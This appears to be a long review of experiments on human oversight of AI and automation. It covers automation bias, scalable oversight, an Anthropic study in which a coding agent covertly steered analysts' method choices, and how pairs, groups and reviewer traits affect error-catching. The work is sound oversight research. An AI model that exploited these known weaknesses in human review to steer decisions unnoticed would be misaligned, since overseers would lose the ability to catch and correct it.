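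People who had no AI, or an AI whose recommendations showed no racial preference, chose applicants from all groups at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases depending on the condition. Some participants followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

Because the applicants were equally qualified, choosing any one of them was defensible. A supervisor who checked these decisions one at a time would have found nothing to correct, although the overall pattern was discriminatory.

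### Checking answers beyond one's own knowledge

In the flight simulation and the marking task, people could find the right answer by looking, but reviewers increasingly have to check work they could not have done themselves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw a long answer written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and could then check it online. Half also received research guidance from the same model, meant to help them test its claims.

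The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. One explanation, suggested by the paper's title, is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Someone who has just read a fluent account of a legal rule may search for that rule, find pages that confirm it exists, and never come across the exception that decides the case. However, the experiment had no group without search access, so it cannot show how much of the added confidence came from searching.

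In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had 192 people ask a language model questions before giving their own answers. The model alone got 75% right and the people using it got 69%, so they replaced more of its right answers with wrong ones than the reverse. Another group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They got 73% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from the model's own score.

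These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that people talking with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Long cross-examination therefore probably didn't explain the pairs' success, although people may also have sent more messages when a question was hard. The researchers suggest that many participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

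That strategy can look like good oversight for a while. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70% right, both on those 40 and on the rest. The reviewer corrects the model's 12 mistakes among the 40 and accepts everything else, which raises the score from 70 to 82. If a better model makes mistakes only on the 60 questions the reviewer can't answer, the reviewer corrects none of them and adds nothing to the model's score.

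### Analysts and their AI agent

Professionals also make many decisions that have no single right answer. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment on such decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to carry out an analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German AI news site KIberblick, the analysts had about an hour to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and to recommend whether to extend or end it.

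The analysts faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

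Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. People who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time by chance, so the result is consistent with analysts following the agent on 72% of the decisions and deciding independently on the rest. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

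Following the agent on a choice between two sound methods is not over-reliance, since neither option is wrong, but it can still affect the result. The coin flips had no statistically significant direct effect on the final recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

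When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A person who finds an argument convincing can fairly give it as their reason without saying where it came from, so this need not be self-deception. Even so, a reviewer's written reasons give an employer poor evidence of independent judgement.

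As in the flight simulation, the machine seems to have helped. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. If the two sets of analysts were comparable, an employer who banned the agent to protect analysts' independence would get much worse work.

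Assigning the agent's preferences by coin flip hid how consistent its choices otherwise were. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Two analysts working separately with the same agent in ordinary use would therefore usually hear the same side of each argument, and a manager could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

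The study was limited to one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to argue for one side, which an agent in normal use might do less consistently.

Other experiments suggest why people might not challenge an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds, presenting itself to some as an AI and to others as a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more open to persuasion. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume that an AI's mind is fixed, so arguing with it seems pointless. Not arguing also removes a defence against persuasion,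 since arguing makes people come up with reasons for their own view. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank. These were conversations about opinions, and a reviewer who is paid to find faults may behave differently.

### Whether experts resist

Researchers disagree about how much automation bias affects experts in realistic work. A 2025 survey of studies on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs) found weaker automation bias when experts did realistic tasks. This comparison can't easily separate the effect of expertise from that of realism, but it is a reason not to assume that hospital consultants are as prone to automation bias as students at a simulator.

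*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which professional radiologists received an AI's predictions, extra information about the patient's context, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

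They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, which it is not if both are based on the same image. If a harmless shadow looks like a tumour to the radiologist, it may well look like one to the AI too. A radiologist who counts the AI's agreement as independent evidence will become too sure of the mistake. So the same person can give the AI's prediction too little weight when it disagrees with them and too much when it agrees.

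*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar result from an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they overrated their own judgement, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A fact-checker might therefore skim a claim because the AI seems confident about it, then trust that hasty reading over the AI's answer. Telling such a person to trust the AI less might restore some of the effort, but it would also make them give even less weight to the AI's predictions.

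Part of the disagreement comes from study design, and both results can be true of the same profession. Goulas and colleagues showed teachers only wrong marks, so accepting one was always a mistake. Their experiment could therefore detect over-reliance but not under-reliance. The experiment with radiologists measured overall performance, where ignoring a correct prediction counts as much as following a wrong one.

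Expertise does not reliably protect people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers with the computer's help. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best reviewers are the safest. In Anthropic's experiment, according to IT之家, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, although its sample of 50 would reveal only large differences.

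Experts may also be worse at noticing that something has influenced them. The Transmitter also describes an experiment without AI in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

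A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. But when people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination usually beat both. This suggests that a reviewer's contribution depends on knowing something the AI does not. For example, a radiologist who has the patient's history may add a lot to an AI that has seen only the scan, but a freelancer checking an answer about surgery has much less to add.

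### Low stakes and frequent errors

Participants in these experiments had little to gain or lose. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, however well the teacher had marked. Mistakes could not crash a real aircraft or make a real child fail a year. People may therefore check less in these experiments than they would at work.

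Work also has pressures that laboratories leave out. A teacher who rejects the AI's mark in a survey doesn't have to fill in a form, keep thirty other students waiting or annoy the head teacher who bought the system. In the earlier model of when objecting is worthwhile, a laboratory lowers both the reward for a correct challenge and the penalty for a mistaken one. The first change discourages challenges and the second encourages them, so laboratory results don't necessarily exaggerate the problem. Paying participants for accuracy addresses only the lower reward, and Recchia and colleagues note that there has been little research on how well such payments work in this kind of task.

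The machines in these experiments also make far more mistakes than many working systems do. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100. Researchers choose high error rates because, if a system erred once in 1,000 cases, a participant who reviewed 100 cases would probably see no errors, and researchers would learn nothing about how people handle them.

The high error rate may nevertheless change how people behave. Some experiments on scalable oversight make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, which gives researchers equal numbers of right and wrong answers to compare. Recchia and colleagues point out that this removes the problem they worry about, that reviewers may defer because they know the AI is usually right. Someone who has caught three errors in the past hour has more reason to keep looking than someone who has seen none for months. People could therefore miss a smaller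 share of errors in the laboratory than at work, though the total harm may still be smaller at work because there are fewer errors to miss.

Experiments can also make errors too easy to see. Goulas and colleagues told teachers which answers were correct so that any remaining deference would come from the label, not from uncertainty about the right mark. They acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue in real marking could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement. The 22% is good evidence that the label matters, but it can't be used to predict how many wrong marks would go uncorrected in a school.

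### From one reviewer to two

An organisation deciding whether to add a second reviewer needs to know both p, the rate at which one reviewer misses events, and r, the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. Average miss rates from people working alone are not enough to calculate r. The students in Skitka's study missed about 41% of the unannounced events. If two such students missed events independently, both would miss the same event about 17% of the time. That figure would rise to 31% if r were 0.6, and to 41% if r were 1.

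Researchers could narrow this range without forming teams, by having people review the same planted errors separately and counting how often they miss the same ones. Each person would have to review several errors, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell a careless reviewer from an error that is hard to spot. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study each marked only one exercise.

Even complete records of this kind describe two people who don't know about each other, so they can't show whether a reviewer looks less carefully when a colleague is also checking, or whether the one who spots an error persuades the other that it is real. In Anthropic's experiment, the analysts gave up 60% of their stated positions when the agent disagreed. A colleague might have helped them keep those positions, or might have sided with the agent.

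## Experiments on pairs and groups of reviewers

A second reviewer can fail to help in two ways. Both reviewers may look less carefully because they share the job, or one may notice an error but not get it corrected. Neither problem can occur when someone works alone, so researchers have to study people reviewing together.

### A second person in the cockpit

After the flight simulation with lone students, Skitka ran another to see whether a crewmate would help. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews, and each crew flew four flights with the automated aid. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

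In the two-person crews, one student chosen at random was the pilot, who followed the target with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, but also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Adding a second person made no significant difference to the number of errors. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Skitka gives these averages for all crews together, so one-person and two-person crews could differ slightly, but a large difference is unlikely. If a student alone missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, two students who missed events independently would both miss only about 0.6 of them, and an experiment with 48 crews of each kind would very probably have detected a difference that large.

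The set-up may explain part of the result. A co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice that a gauge was in the red, tell the pilot, and get the pilot to press the button. Skitka counted only button presses, so the score would have been the same whether the co-pilot never looked or the pilot ignored the co-pilot's warning.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they must. A third group learned that they must check and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These crews made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for crews told that they could check and 3.31 for crews told only that they must. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no significant effect.

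Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This is plausibly because an unannounced event, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people no cue to apply their training, so they catch it only if they happen to be watching. Trained students also still made many commission errors, following 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Sharing the watch

Social loafing was well known before anyone tested for it in people using automation. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. But the cockpit experiment didn't measure how much each crew member looked, so it couldn't show whether loafing was the cause.

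Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), recorded each person's effort in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. The 36 participants were nearly all students. An automated system diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another, such as "temperature high", and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis, a participant had to click open two readings, so the computer could count every full check. Participants also had to do sums and refill a cooling system, and checking took time away from these tasks.

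Some participants were solely responsible for monitoring the chambers. Others learned that a partner at the next workstation was watching the same chambers and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners couldn't talk or see each other's screens.

Of 144 diagnoses, people who were solely responsible fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two members of a pair checked an average of 125 different diagnoses. The 13-diagnosis difference between pairs and individuals was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the gain from a second person. With so few participants, though, they could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

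Their figures also help explain the loss. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would together cover about 137 of the 144. Two who each checked 85 would cover about 119, slightly fewer than the real pairs covered. So partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses. In the earlier formula for two reviewers, sharing the work raised p and left r near zero.

The gap in checking grew with time. People with sole charge checked slightly more as the 48 minutes went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. Pairs did better than lone workers in the first two of the twelve blocks of trials, but most of their advantage then disappeared. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue over a working day, which is ten times as long as this experiment.

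The automated system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the participants had no errors to miss. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as a pair they did no better than one person. Other pairs, who expected feedback on their individual performance, checked about as much as people working alone and together found more failures than one person.

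Whether a 25% drop in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of adding a second person depends on how many failures one person finds alone. If someone alone finds 60% of failures, each member of a pair finds 45%, and the pair together finds 70% if their misses are independent. If someone alone finds 90%, each member finds 67.5% and the pair finds 89%, on the same assumption. Cymek's pairs did no better than one person, so either lone workers must already have found nearly everything or partners must have tended to miss the same failures. An organisation whose reviewers miss many errors might still gain from a second reviewer, even if each then finds a quarter fewer.

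### Checking after someone else

In many workplaces the two checks come one after the other, as when an Allegheny supervisor reviews a case that a screener has already considered. The second person can then see how good the first one is. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 by having two people check the quality of chemical products in turn. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises the results: second checkers who found that the first made almost no errors checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

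The second check exists to catch the defects the first checker missed, so it serves no purpose if the second checker stops looking. Stopping is not obviously unreasonable, though, because if the first checker catches 99 defects in 100, the second has to inspect a great many products to find one more.

*Lean back or lean in?* used a robot as the first reviewer. Its 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board participants had looked at. Half the participants saw red marks where an industrial robot had supposedly found defects. The others worked without the robot or its marks.

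The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images and missed five in the last 80. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five (a miss rate of about 34%), while people working alone found 4.2 (about 16%).

The people who followed the robot uncovered almost all of each board, took their time, and rated their own effort as high. They apparently looked at the defects without noticing them. An employer who monitored how long reviewers spent on each case, or how far they scrolled, would have found nothing wrong.

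This result may be due to long stretches without an error rather than to loafing. The people working alone found defects throughout, about 24 in every 80 images. Those following the robot went through 240 images without finding anything it had missed, which might dull anyone's attention, with or without a partner. The distinction matters little for someone reviewing the output of a good AI system, because that reviewer has both a capable partner and long stretches without an error.

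### Groups that had to agree

In all of these experiments, the partners could check facts that would settle the matter. Panels often have to make a judgement instead, and discuss it until they agree. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of decision in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, using COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

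In total, 326 online workers predicted whether real defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw a profile with eight facts, such as age, race, current charge and earlier offences, along with COMPAS's yes/no prediction. After a practice round with feedback, 93 people judged six defendants alone, and 92 groups (49 trios and 43 pairs) judged six in an online chatroom, where they could move on only once everyone had chosen the same answer. Each right answer earned a $0.40 bonus.

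| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Overrode it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy, all defendants | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, White defendants | about 62% | 58.7% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Groups overrode 32% of wrong predictions and 24% of right ones, while individuals overrode 47% and 37%. In signal detection theory, these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.24 for groups and 0.26 for individuals, which are both very low and practically the same. Discussion made people more reluctant to object, but no better or worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

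The groups' reluctance to override the AI did not hurt their accuracy here, because only about half of the overridden predictions in each condition were wrong, which is the break-even point for yes/no decisions. In a pilot study without the AI, people got just 47.5% of these cases right, so the groups had little knowledge to pool. If the members had been good at spotting the AI's errors, the same reluctance would have seriously hurt their accuracy.

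The rule that everyone must agree probably contributed to the groups' lower override rate. If each member overrode 47% of wrong predictions, as the lone participants did, members judged independently, and divided groups fell back on the AI, pairs would override 22% of wrong predictions and trios 10%. The real groups overrode 32%, so either discussion won some members over or members tended to doubt the same predictions. In both cases, a group that defaults to the AI's answer needs more doubt to overturn it than one person does.

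The chat logs contain examples of groups using the AI in this way. In one, a member thought a 33-year-old charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another disagreed. A third suggested "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first gave way. The AI's prediction also served as a starting point, since an automatic message at the top of each chat stated it and some groups began by discussing whether they agreed. Participants working alone also saw the prediction at the start, so this can explain the difference only if discussion increased the prediction's influence.

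Other groups overrode the AI easily. In one group, a member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. Another objected that the defendant's only earlier offence was as a juvenile, and the others agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups side with the AI when their members hold weak and conflicting views, and reject it when one member disagrees with confidence. They did not test this, but it fits their finding that groups who correctly overrode the AI were more confident in their decision than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale).

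The result on race is more encouraging but less certain. Individuals were about 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate. Most of the improvement came from better predictions about Black defendants. But this was one of three main measures of fairness, and the other two did not differ between individuals and groups. Both predicted reoffending 8 or 9 points more often for Black defendants, although the true rates in the selected cases were equal. The p-value for the accuracy gap was 0.028, and the usual correction for testing three measures would require a value below 0.017.

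The comparison was also not fully random. Chiang and colleagues moved 22 people to the individual condition because they had waited too long for a group to form, and they removed group members who stayed idle for two minutes. Many of the pairs were trios that had lost a member. The people who finished in groups may therefore have been more patient or attentive than the rest. They were also anonymous strangers with no expertise who worked together once. Colleagues on a hospital panel might argue more freely or much less.

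### Did diverse groups follow the AI less?

Chiang and colleagues also looked at whether cognitive diversity mattered. The 13 groups they classed as diverse followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the 79 groups they classed as similar. This appears to support the idea that varied reviewers defer less, but the diverse groups were not reliably more accurate.

The measure came from a task that participants had done earlier, alone and without the AI. Each judged eight defendants whose profiles differed in race and in the seriousness of the charge (felony or misdemeanour) but were otherwise almost identical. The researchers took the share of Black defendants whom a participant expected to reoffend and subtracted the share of White ones, which gives a number r for race (unrelated to the correlation r). They calculated a number c for the charge in the same way. Then they compared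 two members, 1 and 2, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (r₁r₂ + c₁c₂) / (√(r₁² + c₁²) × √(r₂² + c₂²))

If each person's two numbers are drawn as an arrow, two people's similarity is 1 when their arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A group counted as diverse only if every pair of members had a negative similarity.

This measure can give two people the lowest possible similarity, −1, even when they mostly agree. Suppose one person expects only one of eight defendants to reoffend, a Black defendant charged with a felony, and another person also picks only one, a White defendant charged with a misdemeanour. They agree on the other six defendants, but the first person's scores are 0.25 and 0.25 and the second's are −0.25 and −0.25, so their similarity is −1.

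Group size also affects whether a group counts as diverse, because three arrows can all point more than 90 degrees from each other only if they are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If the arrows pointed in random directions, half of all pairs would count as diverse, but only one in sixteen trios would. The diverse groups were therefore probably mostly pairs, and pairs may follow the AI less just because fewer people have to agree.

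The diverse groups also treated matched defendants less equally. Each group judged two defendants whose profiles differed only in race. On average, the similar groups treated the two almost alike, while the diverse groups rated the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend. The average difference was −0.231, which with 13 groups is a net difference of three groups. Chiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of group on many measures, found few differences, and warn against overinterpreting them. The result justifies a larger experiment with a better measure, but it is too weak a basis for an employer to choose a panel.

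### Problems whose answers people can prove

Groups may do better when a member who has the right answer can show the others why it is right. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026), Natali, Marconi and colleagues had master's students solve 19 logic puzzles, each with four possible answers. A simulated AI gave the students answers and explanations that the researchers had written beforehand. It was right on 13 puzzles and wrong on six. To build trust, the researchers made its first nine answers correct.

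All the students first answered alone. Twenty-two of them then saw the AI's answer and gave a final answer by themselves. The others worked face to face in groups of four. Some groups saw the AI's answer and then talked for two minutes. Other groups talked for one minute and settled on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

People working alone finished with 69% right, about the same as the AI's 68%. Groups that saw the AI first finished with 79%, and groups that talked first finished with 75%. Groups were also less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the opposite of what Chiang and colleagues found.

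Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers is the most powerful aid to performance. Their figures for the groups that talked first don't fit this very well. Combining the members' individual answers, weighted by confidence, gave 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and seeing the AI's answers in the last minute reduced them to 19, although the groups also talked during that minute. The paper reports six groups, but its averages imply seven. Either way, the rise from 75% to 79% accuracy after discussion could easily be chance, and neither figure was significantly better than the AI alone.

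Several differences could explain why these groups resisted wrong answers when Chiang's did not. A student who sees which pair of numbers breaks a pattern can show the others, but nobody can prove in this way that a stranger will not commit a crime. The puzzle-solvers had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they were sitting in the same room. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

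In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AIs. An AI's wrong answer misled teams that were initially right in only 1.7% of cases, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. It was more harmful still when one AI backed a team's own wrong answer, as the team then failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals received advice from one, three or five AIs. In tasks about income and dating, they were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. Reliance did not rise consistently with the number of AIs. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, which is the idea behind AI devil's advocates.

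People may also give a colleague's view more weight than it deserves. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, a study of medical-style choices, participants picked the more likely diagnosis more often as the evidence for it grew, whether the advice came from people or from AIs. But they weighted human advice differently from equally valid AI advice, perhaps because they trusted people more or felt more social pressure to agree with them. A reviewer who repeats the AI's answer to a colleague could therefore make it more persuasive without adding any evidence.

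### Deciding whether to use a system at all

Some panels review a whole system instead of its individual outputs. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people without technical training to decide whether Austria's public employment agency should use an algorithm that scores job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency had shelved such a system in 2021 after objections about privacy. Twelve participants worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. All could consult 36 cards about the system, including its data, calculations and political background.

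Before deciding, participants answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker, such as whether he could appeal and how the system would classify him. People working alone generally did better than groups. Several of them calculated his exact score, while every group made an educated guess. Some groups lost track of the information or gave up on the harder cards. Part of the difference may be due to time. People working alone had 20 minutes to read and 20 to answer, while groups had only 15 for each because the researchers had reserved ten minutes for a joint decision.

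Seven of the eight groups voted against the system. In one of them, three of the four members had started out in favour. One of these three read the cards on how the system weighed each characteristic, and was shocked that it favoured men and counted caring duties against women only. The other two also changed their minds, and one said these were strong arguments.

The only group to vote in favour was made up of four retired people, three of whom were initially against. They had read mostly about the data and little about the weights. One member kept to "yes", and the others switched one by one. One of them said this was "not because I've changed my mind" but to reach a common answer, and another voted yes while still leaning towards no. Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink, because the members were openly unsure and did not believe they all agreed.

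In both groups one person swayed the decision, much as Chiang and colleagues suspected had happened in their own groups. The two groups differed in what that person had read. If the member who studied the weights had missed those cards, or if a persuasive supporter of the system had spoken first, that group might have voted the other way too.

The two groups of job counsellors and trainers, whose members knew and trusted each other, worked together best. Familiarity seems to have made them readier to ask questions and admit confusion, though they also knew more about the subject. Janis's model suggests that familiarity should instead have put them at greater risk of groupthink. The two groups of job-seekers struggled most. Some members stopped trying to follow the explanations and didn't ask the others for help. These were the people the system would have scored, and a panel that included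 them only for their point of view might not have heard it.

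## Studies of reviewers' backgrounds and of mixed panels

A manager choosing reviewers can find out their age, training, experience and views on AI, and some of these traits may predict how many AI errors a person catches. How many errors two people catch together also depends on whether they miss different ones. Several large experiments have tested individual traits, but there is much less evidence on how to combine people.

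### Attitudes to AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and, for each one, marked the AI's figure for a given year and type of emission as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

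About a week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, so an employer who recruits online workers without asking about their attitudes may get a fairly trusting group.

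Men were more accurate than women, and people aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than younger adults. Compared with Asian Americans, Black participants were less accurate, and White participants flagged fewer figures but were about as accurate. Nobody did the task without the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show whether these groups responded differently to the AI or just differed in how well they read tables.

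The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often the AI was wrong. They flagged more of the right figures as well as more of the wrong ones, and in this task suspicion paid. Someone who flagged everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. With a better AI, the ranking could reverse, as these invented figures show:

| | Wrong figures flagged | Right figures flagged | Accuracy when 4 in 7 are wrong | Accuracy when 1 in 20 is wrong |
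|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 80% | 35% | 74% | 66% |
| Enthusiast | 60% | 20% | 69% | 79% |

With the more accurate AI, the sceptic's extra false alarms outweigh the extra errors they catch, as reviewer B's did in the earlier example. Hiring sceptics therefore makes most sense when the AI is often wrong or when missed errors are especially harmful.

Beck and colleagues also varied the effort of objecting. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type the correct one, which raises k, the effort term in the earlier model of when objecting is worthwhile. People who had to type flagged fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues present the reduced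 flagging and additional misses as a loss of engagement, but the extra effort seems to have discouraged at least as many mistaken objections as justified ones. If misses are the greater danger, one group could flag errors and another correct them, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the AI's first three figures all right or all wrong. But the type of error mattered a great deal. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what to count. The rules were on the screen, but applying them took some understanding of emissions reporting, and a sceptic without that understanding has little basis for deciding which figures to doubt.

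### Experience, expertise and thinking style

People can be sceptical of AI because they know its weaknesses or because they know nothing about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) directly measured knowledge of AI and experience with it among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. The advice was right or wrong at random.

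Horowitz and Kahn combined people's familiarity with AI, their experience of programming and AI applications, and their answers to two quiz questions into an index of AI background. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest scores would switch answers 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. For example, someone who has used a chatbot for a month may have seen what it can do without yet learning how it fails.

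But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. On average, participants correctly identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, which gave many of them little reason to prefer their own answers. Few participants were experts. Only 25 got full marks on the quiz, and the average index score was 0.23, while the highest was 0.86. The study is decent evidence that reliance on AI does not simply rise or fall with experience, but it does not show that experienced people catch more AI errors.

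Knowing the subject may protect reviewers from wrong AI advice more than knowing about AI does, though the protection looks modest. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons for its wrong answer, the two groups did not differ significantly. Tutors may know enough to doubt an unexplained answer but still be convinced by a plausible argument for it.

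Thinking style is an even less certain guide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested people who were writing with an AI's help and had to judge whether its output contained errors. Those who scored higher for actively open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to consider evidence against their own views, were less accurate. Each one-point rise in the score went with 28% lower odds of a correct judgement. Selecting the more open-minded participants as reviewers would therefore have lowered accuracy. They may have accepted the AI's mistakes too easily or doubted sound outputs too readily.

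### Reviewers' own preferences

Reviewers can also be biased, which matters if their job is to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this for the European Commission with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The hirers earned more if the person they chose had done more sums, and the lenders earned more if the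 person had repaid more.

Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI gave one applicant a plus and the other a minus, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. That is roughly what would happen if they followed the AI on one decision in ten and tossed a coin for the rest. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

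Although weak, this influence changed who was chosen. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' stated preferences, such as Italians' preference for Italian applicants, affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

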